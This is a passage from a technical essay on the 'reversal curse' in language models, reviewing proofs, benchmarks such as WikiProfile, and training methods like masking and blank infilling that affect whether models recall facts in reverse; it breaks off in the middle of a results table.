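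A person who could inspect the whole table could find the fact from either end, since the only positive score in column B is in row A. The model can't do this because it only reads along a row. On the one-way view, then, the weights contain the link between A and B, but the model has no operation that follows it backwards from B to A.

### Why the scores are not symmetric

If W(A, B) and W(B, A) were instead a single number, the same training step would raise it to 0.75. The probability p(A | B) would then rise to e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3), or about 0.41, without any training on the reverse order.

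A dot product would have this effect. If each token had one vector u, and the score for a pair were u_A · u_B, the score would be the same in both orders. A transformer's score is closer to

score of B after A = w_U(B)ᵀ M w_E(A)

where w_E(A) is the vector for A as an input, w_U(B) is the vector for B as a possible output, and M stands for everything the layers do in between. The score of A after B uses w_U(A) and w_E(B), which are two other vectors. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, but even then the two scores are equal only if M is symmetric too, and nothing in ordinary training requires that.

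*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a simple version of M that stores which token u tends to follow which token v:

M = Σ log π(u | v) w_U(u) w_E(v)ᵀ

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens, and π(u | v) is the probability that u follows v. The input vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so multiplying M by w_E(A) leaves almost only the terms for tokens that follow A. Multiplying M by w_E(B) likewise leaves almost only the terms for tokens that follow B. The term that links A to B contributes almost nothing to this second product because it contains w_E(A). The transposed matrix would lead from B back to A, but a transformer never applies it when it generates text.

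A language model needs this asymmetry because "York" often follows "New", but "New" rarely follows "York". If all vectors had the same length, a dot product would also make every token its own best match, and the model would tend to repeat itself. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, raise a similar problem with changing the loss function. A symmetric loss applied to "John is tall" might also teach a model to write "tall is John".

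### The proof for a one-layer transformer

Zhu and colleagues prove that the four-token result also holds for a simplified one-layer transformer. The model trains on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. Some pairs occur in both directions, so the training data contain evidence that one arrow reverses the other. The remaining pairs occur in only one direction in training, and the model is tested on the other.

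The proof combines several of the model's trained matrices into one table Y of *effective weights*, with a row and a column for each of the M tokens in the vocabulary. As in the table W above, Y(A, B) is the score B receives when A is the entity in the prompt. With enough training, the probability of B after "A →" approaches 1. If training showed the pair only in this direction, the probability of A after "B ←" stays at or below 1/M, the probability under a uniform guess.

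The reason is the same as in the toy example. B occurs only as the last token of its sentence, so the model never uses row B to make a prediction during training, and the row stays at zero. Zhu and colleagues start all the effective weights at zero because the random weights of an untrained model produce scores very close to zero.

They prove a related result for a simpler model, with random vectors for the tokens and a single matrix between input and output. With enough dimensions, the vectors are nearly perpendicular, so training on one pair hardly affects the scores of another. The training loss can then fall as low as desired while the loss on the direction missing from training stays high. This also holds for a model that starts from pretrained weights, provided its initial probabilities for the new pairs are close to a uniform guess, so the result is relevant to finetuning as well as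 training from scratch.

The theorems do not cover deeper networks, so the researchers tested those by experiment. They trained a 24-layer GPT-2 model on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. The model learned the 340 training sentences almost perfectly. When tested on the 60 pairs in the direction it had not seen, it gave the correct answer no more probability than a uniform guess among its 800 tokens would.

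They also gave the trained model one entity at a time and recorded the score of every possible partner. The correct partner scored high in each direction included in the training data, but always close to zero in the missing direction. Models with 12 and 48 layers failed in the same way, as did models with longer names, much smaller vectors, or embeddings that stayed fixed during training. When a separate experiment put the forward fact in the prompt, the models reversed it successfully.

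These experiments are stronger evidence for the one-way view than the theorem is, because a 24-layer network has many more ways to connect the two directions. But 140 two-way examples are very few for learning a general rule.

### What the view predicts

If the model has only a forward entry for Tom Cruise, editing that entry should not change its answer about who Pfeiffer's son is. A probe should be able to read "Pfeiffer" from the activations at Cruise's name, but not "Cruise" from the activations at Pfeiffer's. A model that has learned the fact in both orders should have two entries in different weights, so an edit could damage one without affecting the other.

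A model with no path from Pfeiffer to Cruise could still recognize him as her son if the prompt lists four actors and asks which of them is, because the forward entry can work once his name is in the prompt. Early layers add "Pfeiffer" to the vector at his name, and later attention can compare this with the name in the question. Similarly, someone with a phone book and four names could quickly find out which of them has a given number.

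A model that can't recall an answer but recognises it in a list could still be storing the fact one way. Recognising the answer shows that the model has stored the link in some form, but not that it can retrieve A from B. Better evidence against the view would be a model that produced A from B without seeing any candidates, after training on that fact only in the forward order.

### Where the proofs may not apply

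The one-layer model that Zhu and colleagues analyse cannot learn what reversal is. In a three-token sentence, the arrow is the last token before the answer. The analysis assumes that this token does not attend to itself, so it can attend only to the first entity. The prediction therefore depends on that entity alone, and the model gives the same answer after "B →" as after "B ←", however many examples of inverse pairs it is trained on. The theorem correctly rules out reversal in this model, but the model could not have learned the rule anyway.

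The proof also treats the table as a single matrix, while transformers build it by multiplying smaller ones. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), coauthored by Hanlin Zhu, the first author of the 2024 proof, shows that this difference affects which solution training favours. Under its assumptions, training a product of matrices leads towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Roughly speaking, this favours tables built from fewer independent patterns.

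The simplest case is a table for one pair, with rows for the entity given and columns for the answer. If the training data contain only A→B, the A→B cell must hold a 1. The table's nuclear norm is 1 if the other cells are zero, and 2 if the B→A cell also holds a 1. Minimizing the norm therefore leaves the B→A cell at zero, so the model cannot reverse the fact.

Sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" contain no information about who married whom, but adding them means the table must also have a 1 for A→A and for B→B. Filling in the reverse direction now lowers the nuclear norm, from √5 (about 2.24) with the B→A cell empty to 2 with a 1 in every cell. Ma and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer generalises in this way for any number of pairs, if the vector for the inverse relation is the exact opposite of the vector for the forward one.

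This was only partly successful in a real model. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, finetuned on 100 randomly matched couples, answered about 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with none after training on the forward facts alone. Simple identity sentences did not work. The successful version included sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which make Alice the answer to a question about a wife without mentioning Bob. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names.

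Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, got ordinary transformers to reverse facts without any identity sentences. They represented each entity as a single symbol with its own trainable vector. For thousands of entities, they trained the models on every fact in both directions. For a separate group of entities, they trained the models on each fact in one direction and tested them on the other.

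The models' mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, ranged from 0.81 to 0.975. Even a one-layer model reached 0.964 when the two-way group had 100,000 entities. These models implemented the symmetry, though Nanda had doubted that there was any reasonable way for a transformer to do so.

One likely reason Wang and Sun's models succeeded where the 24-layer model failed is the number of two-way examples, since 100,000 entities provide far more evidence than 140 pairs. Another may be that they used the same vector to represent an entity both as an input and as an answer, as suggested by the fact that they scored their answers against the embeddings of all the concepts. That would bring them closer to the symmetric score that makes reversal automatic.

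The failure came back when the entities had names made of ordinary tokens. Wang and Sun suggest that a network then forms one representation of an entity in its lower layers, when it reads the name as a subject, and a different one in its upper layers, when it predicts the name as an object. If it does not connect the two, it treats a fact and its reverse as unrelated. This is close to the one-way view, but in this explanation the separation comes from how models learn names, so better training or a different design might overcome it.

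Facts can also share structure, which the proofs exclude by giving each pair its own tokens. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts lookup tables with "geometric memory", in which a model arranges the vectors of its entities so that the dot product of any two reflects how closely they are connected. The researchers trained transformers to memorise the links in a network of entities, and the vectors came to reflect the shape of the whole network, including the distances between entities that had never appeared together.

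Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it important to include every link in both directions for their large network "to dodge the reversal curse", although smaller networks may not need this. Since a dot product is symmetric, one would expect a model that relies on it to reverse its facts easily. A celebrity's mother may appear in the training text only with that one child, which gives a model even less structure of this kind to use.

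## The view that the link is stored but cannot be recalled from the other side

Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion tested much stronger models than those in the first reversal experiments. They conclude that the weights store the link between the two entities, but the models fail to recall it from the second one. Their title refers to two ways a model can get an answer wrong. An empty shelf means the model never stored the fact, while a lost key means it stored the fact but cannot retrieve it from the question.

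### The WikiProfile benchmark

To tell the two apart, they built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. The band's name appears before Paterson's in the article, so the forward question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band.

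| What the questions test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The article's text up to "along with bassist", for the model to complete; the same passage with a question about the bassist at the end |
| Recall, forward | 2 | Who was the bassist that formed Love and Money with the three from Friends Again? |
| Recall, reverse | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with the three from Friends Again? |
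| Recognition | 4 | Each of the four recall questions with four options |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and filtered the questions. The researchers then checked by hand 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and threw out 43 as faulty.

They put every question to 13 models from OpenAI and Google, eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded these, and on a sample of 4,160 answers a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it 98.2% of the time. The grade for a question is

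g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Evasive or half-right answers are excluded from the grade, so a model with three correct answers, one wrong one and four that the grader could not judge gets 0.75. A grade above 0.5 is a pass. Passing either encoding task counts as encoding the fact, and passing all four recall questions counts as knowing it. The models always do the encoding tasks without thinking, because otherwise they might deduce the answer. Each fact falls into one of five profiles, depending on the results.

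| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

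The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall 26–34% of them. Increasing model size mainly improved encoding. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

### Reverse questions with and without options

Calderon and colleagues compared the two directions using only facts that a model encodes, and counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered both wordings of a question correctly. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts on forward questions and 74% on reverse questions. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse.

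The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when models had four options to choose from. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Thinking also narrowed the gap. It added 12 points to GPT-5's forward recall and 19 to its reverse recall, which cut the difference from 9 points to 2.

The researchers argue that a model without a link from the second entity to the first should fail reverse questions in any format. Since the models pick the right answer when it is shown to them, they conclude that the reversal curse must be "a recall phenomenon rather than a lack of bidirectional association". They find the same pattern in rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages, nearly as many as the 99.5% from the most visited fifth. But it recalls only 63.3% of the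 encoded facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited.

Some simple explanations do not account for the gap. It remains when the researchers include facts that a model does not encode, and when they compare only answers of the same type, such as people with people. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 tests. The researchers acknowledge that their facts come only from Wikipedia, which covers fairly prominent subjects, and that each question takes a single step to answer, so the results may not apply to other material.

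A 9-point gap is also much smaller than the gap in the finetuned models, which failed almost completely in the reverse direction. Either the leading models can follow links backwards much better than the finetuned ones, or their training text stated most of these facts in both orders.

### What the encoding test leaves out

Both encoding tasks test only the forward direction. The model reads about Love and Money and has to produce Bobby Paterson, which it could do with a one-way lookup. Calderon and colleagues wrote no reverse version because the answer would frequently be the page's title, so the passage would often contain it. That is sensible, but it means that "encoded" shows only that the forward direction is in the weights, which the one-way view already includes. The case for a link that also runs in reverse therefore rests on the multiple-choice results.

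Those results also have weaknesses. In the question about Paterson's band, one of the three wrong options is Friends Again, which appears in the question as the band the other members had left. A model can rule it out without knowing anything about Love and Money.

Reverse questions also tend to include extra clues. The film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Other films premiered there too, so the reverse question also has to name the director, Paola Cortellesi. A model could then answer from her name, without any link from the festival to the film.

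### Checking each candidate forward

Even if the answer options were perfect, a model that can recall a fact in only one direction could check each option in that direction, just as a reader with a phone book and four names can look up each name to see which one has a given number. Bayes' theorem shows how well such a check can work.

Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Suppose a model can get from a band to the venue of its first gig but has no path from a venue to a band. The prompt lists three bands and asks which of them first played at the Boardwalk. Going forward from each name, the model gives the Boardwalk a probability of 0.6 for Oasis, 0.02 for the second band and 0.01 for the third. If the three bands were equally likely to begin with, then

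P(Oasis | Boardwalk) = (⅓ × 0.6) / (⅓ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 0.02 + ⅓ × 0.01) = 0.6 / 0.63 ≈ 0.95

The model can be 95% sure of Oasis even though no step in the calculation goes from the Boardwalk to a band. Unlike with two differently ordered sentences, Bayes' theorem applies here because all three probabilities are about where a band played its first gig, and because the prompt supplies the bands.

Only the ratios between the probabilities matter. With probabilities of 0.06, 0.002 and 0.001, the answer is still 95%, so a model could recognise Oasis even if it would rarely name the Boardwalk when asked directly. But without a list, it would have to run the same check on every band it had read about, and there is no obvious way to do that in a single pass through the network.

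*A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) describes a "channel" method that uses this calculation to classify text. The method scores each possible label by how probable the text is given that label, and a program outside the model compares the scores. A transformer answering a multiple-choice question would have to do something similar internally, which the findings of Geva and colleagues make plausible.

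A one-way store of this kind is a serious possibility, because the simplified transformer that Ma and colleagues analyse develops one when trained only on forward facts.

Calderon and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but their main finding fits it. On a forward multiple-choice question, a one-way model recalls the fact from the name in the question and compares it with the options. On a reverse question, it recalls facts from the names in the options and compares them with the question. Both use the same link, stored in the forward direction, so they should be about equally hard, which is what the study found.

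### What happens when the names come second

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* comes closer to distinguishing the two readings because Zhengkai Lin and colleagues controlled the order of the training text. They finetuned six chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the name-first and description-first sets about invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the set with both orders.

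They then tested each fact with open questions and multiple-choice questions. The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions came from the same set as the right one. The score for open questions is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's reply. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25%. The ranges below cover the six models.

| Order in the training text | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
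|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Forward: name given, description wanted | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Reverse: description given, name wanted | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Forward: description given, name wanted | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Reverse: name given, description wanted | 5–11% | 24–28% |

The name-first results look like those of Calderon and colleagues, but more extreme. The models almost never recalled a name from its description, but picked it from four options about 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues similarly conclude that the reversal curse is more likely a problem of recalling backwards than a failure to understand that A and B are the same person.

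The description-first results are much harder to fit into that account. Asked who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, these models usually answered Uriah Hawthorne when given no options. When given four options that included his name, they did no better than chance. If a recognition test could reveal links that models fail to recall, it should certainly have revealed links that they recalled easily. Two models with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did models that had learned about invented books and their plots.

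Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start recall from names. They asked four of the finetuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. Even when the question gave a description that the models had learned to complete, 70–89% of the facts they wrote began with a name. One model wrongly wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, then chose him as the answer. When asked about real celebrities, the original chat models began with a name more than 90% of the time. The researchers also traced how strongly names and descriptions influenced the answer inside the network, and found that names dominated in the middle and later layers.

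Candidate checking accounts for all four rows of the table if it starts from names. After name-first training, the models can recall a description from its name, so they can solve both kinds of multiple-choice question. They can solve neither kind after description-first training, because they can't recall the description when given the name.

The models failed on the description-first set, even though names and descriptions appeared together just as often there. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the models pick whichever option often appeared near the words of the question. Lin and colleagues answer this objection in the same way, but they say only that co-occurrence cannot be the full explanation.

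Training for 20 rounds instead of 3 did not reduce the tendency. Adding multiple-choice questions with answers about other invented people improved the models' scores for those people only. The researchers suspect that the tendency comes from pretraining text that usually puts the name first. The pattern stayed the same when they invented names about as long as the descriptions, which ruled out the difference in length as the cause.

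Candidate checking does not explain everything, though. A model that checked four names perfectly should score close to its forward recall of over 90%, well above the 65–78% in the table. Asking the models to write down a fact first lowered their scores on name-first reverse questions to between 33% and 60%, probably because a model writing a sentence has to choose one name before it has checked any of them, and can then attach the description from the question to that name. The comparison may work better when the network handles all the names at once, but these experiments do not show how it does so.

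### Candidates that the model does not see

If the names help because they are in the prompt, they should stop helping when an experimenter limits the choice to a few names without showing them to the model. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues ran nearly this test in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same invented celebrities, gave it a description from the name-first set, and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names, none of which was in the prompt.

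The model scored close to zero, far below the 25% that guessing would give. A model answered almost every question correctly when the training documents were in its prompt instead of its finetuning data.

Together with the 65–78% that Lin and colleagues found for visible options, this suggests that models need to read the candidates, not just have fewer to choose from. Anyone who holds that the link from description to name is stored has to explain why the right name had no advantage over three others.

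But the near-zero score partly reflects a bias toward certain names. Lampinen and colleagues also trained the model on celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so it had seen some names as answers to descriptions. It always preferred those names, whatever the description. A weak link to the right name could have existed but been too weak to overcome this bias. Berglund and colleagues' log-probability comparison is some evidence against such a link, since it compared the correct name with a random one and found no preference for the correct name.

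The two experiments also used different models and scoring methods, which can matter a good deal. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares letting a model write its answer, scoring the option labels, and scoring the full text of the options. For one GPT model, each method gave the best accuracy under some conditions.

### Recognition can have a direction too

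Calderon and colleagues treat recognition as roughly the same from either side, but He, He and colleagues (2025) found a difference even with both names in the prompt. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, they asked models yes-or-no questions about four symmetric relations: siblings, spouses, neighbouring territories and twinned towns. Their example is the footballer Diego Maradona, whose brother Raul is much less well known. The 13-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 accepted that Diego has a sibling named Raul but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

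OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could count how often each name occurs in it. Models recognised a fact more often when the sentence began with the frequent name and ended with the rare one. When both names were frequent, the difference was not significant.

The pattern suggests that models check a fact better from some starting points than from others, which fits poorly with the idea of a single link that they can recognize equally well from either end. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers counted "yes" answers to true statements. A model that tends to say yes whenever a sentence starts with a famous name would produce the same result without checking the fact.

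### How many of the facts appear in both orders

GPT-5's 74% on reverse questions seems high for a model with a one-way store. Such a model could reach that score if its training text had stated most of the facts in both orders. As a rough estimate, about 89% of the facts it can recall forward would have to appear in the other order as well (74 / 82.9 ≈ 0.89). The estimate assumes that the model recalls a fact equally well in both directions if it has read it in both orders, and otherwise never recalls it in reverse.

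Calderon and colleagues could not check this because OpenAI and Google keep their training data secret. Their labels "forward" and "reverse" refer to the order in which the names appear in one Wikipedia article. An article about Bobby Paterson might well name him before Love and Money, and for a model trained on that article, the "reverse" question would be a forward one.

A count by Lin and colleagues gives some idea of how common each order is. They took sentences that mention a person by name from 16,400 English Wikipedia articles, and a language model classified a person's name as the subject in 76.9% of the valid ones and something else as the subject in the other 23%. If each mention of a fact had an independent 23% chance of using the less common order, a fact mentioned nine times would have about a 91% chance of appearing in that order at least once.

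These figures are only an illustration. The subject of a sentence is not always the first thing it names, websites copy sentences from each other, and one mention in the other order may not be enough for a model to learn it. Still, requiring 89% is not absurd for facts that many texts repeat, though it is harder to believe for obscure ones. In OLMo's training data, about two thirds of the named entities that He and colleagues examined occur fewer than 1,000 times, and perhaps only a few of those mentions state any particular fact.

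On the one-way view, a model must have seen a fact in both orders to pass the test for knowing it. Facts from popular pages are more likely to appear in both orders, so this view would also predict the popularity gap that Calderon and colleagues found.

Related facts may help as well. Lampinen and colleagues finetuned models on a made-up hierarchy of 110 categories, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The models could then reverse some facts that they had seen in only one direction. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it may use the wings to infer that eagles are birds. Facts on Wikipedia come with many related facts of this kind, which the invented celebrities lacked.

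The improvement from thinking also fits both views. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not recall directly, and no more than 20% of those they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking helps a model find what it has stored. But a model can also write out several Manchester bands as candidates and check each one in the forward direction, which would likewise work only for facts it had encoded in that direction.

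### Tests that would separate the two readings

A later study makes it less likely that models that can recall a fact from both sides rely on a single shared record of it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that can answer reverse questions because their training had them fill in hidden words. The models succeeded only if training had required them to predict the entity they later had to recall, and internal measurements suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. The study does not address the models that Calderon and colleagues tested.

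The most direct test would be to ask a model with public training data the WikiProfile questions, and sort the facts by whether that data states them in one order or both. An index that He and colleagues built of OLMo's training text can already search for 100 entities in 20 minutes, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary search. If the one-way view is right, reverse recall should be close to zero for facts that appear in only one order, while multiple-choice scores should stay high. If the link is stored but hard to reach, some prompts that don't mention any candidates should produce the right name for those facts too.

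The prompts could add context about the fact, but nothing that identifies the answer in another way, such as the name of the film's director. The model would also have to answer without reasoning first, since it could otherwise generate candidate answers.

Researchers could also choose the wrong options for a multiple-choice question based on the model's forward probabilities for them. In the Oasis example, replacing the second band with one for which the model gives the Boardwalk a probability of 0.5 would lower the result for Oasis from 95% to 0.6 / 1.11, or about 54%. A model that relies on forward checks should be much less accurate with wrong options like this one. A model that can also recall Oasis from the Boardwalk has a second source of evidence, so its accuracy should fall less.

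## The view that training method and data cause the limit and can remove it

The evidence so far comes mostly from models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token of text in its original order. A third view is that this training causes the limit, and that a neural network trained differently or on rearranged text need not have it. Researchers have tested this by changing the training objective in some experiments and the training text in others. Several of these changes raise reverse recall from zero to 70% or more.

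Whether such a result shows generalisation depends on how the model was trained on the tested fact. If a model has trained on "B is A" as well as "A is B", it has learned the fact in both directions, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it can reverse facts. If training never required it to produce A from B, a correct answer is generalisation. Masked training falls between these cases, because the text states the fact only in the forward order, but the model has to fill in A while B is visible.

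### The probabilities that left-to-right training skips

One could predict a token from any selection of the other tokens in a text, or from none. With three tokens, that makes 12 probabilities. Left-to-right training directly covers only the three factors whose product is the probability of the text:

p(x₁), p(x₂ | x₁), p(x₃ | x₁x₂)

It skips the other nine:

p(x₂), p(x₃), p(x₃ | x₁), p(x₃ | x₂), p(x₁ | x₂), p(x₁ | x₃), p(x₁ | x₂x₃), p(x₂ | x₃), p(x₂ | x₁x₃)

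The last five probabilities use a later token to predict an earlier one. If x₁ stands for Cruise and x₃ for Pfeiffer, predicting Cruise from Pfeiffer requires p(x₁ | x₃). A text of ten tokens has 5,120 probabilities in total, and left-to-right training covers ten of them.

The factors could come in any order. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, point out that D tokens have D! possible orders, and that the chain rule of probability gives the same total for each. For two tokens:

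p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) × p(x₁ | x₂)

Any true probability distribution satisfies this equation, but a network trained only on the left side may not, because training has not adjusted its outputs for the right side. Kitouni and colleagues call this mismatch the factorization curse and treat the reversal curse as one case of it. A model that has memorised a list of footballers' names, each followed by the player's statistics, might similarly invent names when asked which players meet certain criteria.

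Like Bayes' theorem, the equation applies only to a single string, so it doesn't directly link "Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer" to "Pfeiffer's son is Cruise". Kitouni and colleagues assume that it generally doesn't matter whether a model fills in a blank at the start of the first sentence or completes the second. Later work found that the step from one to the other needs its own explanation.

### Masking at every rate

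*The Factorization Curse* proposes hiding random tokens and training the model to restore them from those still visible. Google's earlier model BERT was also trained this way, but with a fixed 15% of tokens hidden. At that rate, a model rarely has to produce a whole name, because it can usually see part of the name and guess the rest. If each token is hidden independently, the chance of hiding all of a three-token name is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. The model also gets little practice at writing from a short prompt.

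Kitouni and colleagues instead draw a new masking rate r between 0 and 100% for each text. The chance of hiding all three tokens is then the average of r³ over all rates, which is 25%. They show that this objective is equivalent to averaging the usual loss over every possible order of predicting the tokens.

They compared four kinds of training on three tasks. The first used invented key-value pairs, and the second asked for the names of 10,000 invented people from their birth dates. The third, WikiReversal, used Wikipedia passages and questions about them. Each cell gives forward accuracy, then reverse accuracy.

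| Training | Key–value pairs | Invented biographies | WikiReversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 14% / 4.3% |
| Next token, with each text also reversed token by token | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | – |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21% / 22% | 8% / 8% | 3.4% / 2.7% |
| Masking at every rate | 100% / 100% | 100% / 68% | 11% / 7.9% |

The invented data never included a tested fact in reverse. But training made the masked models produce the earlier item from the later one, which is the direction tested.

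The gain on Wikipedia was small, and forward accuracy fell. Mistral 7B, a much larger pretrained model, reached 21% accuracy forward and 5.2% in reverse after next-token finetuning on the same passages. Its reverse accuracy was about the same before finetuning, so the finetuning taught it almost nothing in that direction.

Some of the scores may be low because questions such as "Who was born in Laurino?" have one answer in the dataset but many in the world. The masked model did much better in a second version of the test, where its training data could include the forward question about the same fact. It answered 46% of reverse questions, compared with 6.2% for the next-token model.

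To test whether models reverse relations that they shouldn't, Kitouni and colleagues used chains of three entities, where A points to B and B points to C. A model that swaps freely could answer either A or C when asked what B points to. Next-token models trained on unmarked reversed text gave the swapped answer 44% of the time. The masked model and a next-token model trained on reversed text set off by markers made no such errors and scored 100% in both directions.

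On the invented biographies, the masked models' reverse accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that the models learn the reverse direction slowly because the useful combinations of hidden and visible tokens may come up too rarely. For two names of three tokens each, masking at random rates hides all of the first name and none of the second only about once in 140 times.

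### One model with two objectives

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* provides the cleanest test of the training objective. It uses GLM models, which can train either by next-token prediction or by blank infilling, in which the model reads the text on both sides of a gap and then writes the missing words one token at a time. The researchers finetuned the same GLM models with each objective on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, then tested them on facts that the training text had stated name first.

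| Model | Training objective | Forward: description wanted | Reverse: name wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next token | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Next token | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | Next token | 67.3% | 0% |
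| Llama, 7 billion parameters | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | Next token | 58.7% | 0% |
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

Only the training objective changed for each GLM model; the starting weights and sentences stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the objective causes the failure on these facts. The result is still compatible with one-way lookup, because training a model to fill in a name while the description is visible could create the second entry, from description to name, that next-token training never makes.

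Llama has no blank-infilling mode, so the researchers developed BICO to give it a similar one. During finetuning, BICO hides 15% of the tokens and lets each position use information from both sides. Half of the training steps still use ordinary next-token prediction, so the model remains able to write. After finetuning, Llama reads and writes from left to right as before, but it can recall a name from a description. Reading from left to right when answering a question therefore doesn't prevent reverse recall.

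A fixed masking rate worked here, though it had failed in Kitouni and colleagues' experiments. Llama could already write fluently and the names were short, which may explain the difference. Raising the rate to 45% changed little.

Both methods failed in the other half of the dataset, where the text put the description first and the model had to recall it from the name. BICO made the correct description more probable, but rarely probable enough for the model to write it out exactly. BICO also helped only slightly outside name recall, raising accuracy from 5.3% to 6.5% on school maths problems rewritten so that the model must work backwards from the answer.

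### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models use masking throughout training, at every rate. For each text, training draws a number t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and adjusts the model to restore the hidden tokens. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes. The best-known example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2025.

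LLaDA's developers tested reversal with lines of Chinese poetry. LLaDA beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given one, but GPT-4o was considerably better at supplying the line after. LLaDA's advantage was its similar performance in both directions. The test used existing poems, so the developers could not control what either model's training data contained about them.

Jeon and colleagues argue that the usual explanation for such results, that the model learns from context on both sides, leaves out a step. Masking the sentence "A is B" can produce the exercise "___ is B", with A as the answer. The reverse question, "B is ___", has the same clue and answer in swapped positions, and the training text never contains that order. A network could in principle learn to answer the first question without learning to answer the second.

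Their explanation uses a one-layer model and a table of effective weights like the one in Zhu and colleagues' proof. As before, Y(B, A) is the score that A receives when B is the input. If the blank is at position i and B is at position j, then

score of A at the blank = αᵢⱼ × Y(B, A) + contributions from the other tokens

Here αᵢⱼ is the share of the blank's attention that goes to B. This share depends on the positions of the blank and B, but Y(B, A) does not if the model uses relative positional encoding. With this method, common in current language models, the distance between two tokens affects how much attention one gives the other but not what information passes between them.

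Training on "___ is B" raises Y(B, A), the score that B gives to A, and lowers the score that B gives to every other token. Answering the reverse question uses the same entry, which next-token training on "A is B" never changes.

Suppose training has raised Y(B, A) to 4 in a vocabulary of four tokens, and all other contributions are zero. If the blank gives B 60% of its attention in the forward arrangement, A's score is 2.4 and its probability is e^2.4 / (e^2.4 + 3), or about 0.79. If the blank gives B only 30% in the reverse arrangement, A's score is 1.2 and its probability is about 0.53, still well above the 0.25 of a uniform guess.

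The argument also requires the blank to attend to B in the reverse arrangement. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average for RoPE, the most common relative encoding, which rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on position. The proof assumes statistical properties of the vectors that they acknowledge nobody has established for practical models. For ALiBi, an encoding that only adds a distance term to the attention score, the correlation is exactly 1.

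They tested this on short sequences containing a lowercase letter and its capital, padded with zeros. In training, the lowercase letter always came first, as in "dD0" or "d0D". In the test, the capital came first and the models had to produce the lowercase letter. The table gives the scores for this reverse direction. Every model in it scored above 97% in the forward direction.

| Length of sequence | Masked, absolute positions | Masked, RoPE | Masked, ALiBi | Next token |
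|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5% | 43.1% | 99.8% | 0% |
| 20 | 27.8% | 55.7% | 99.5% | 0% |

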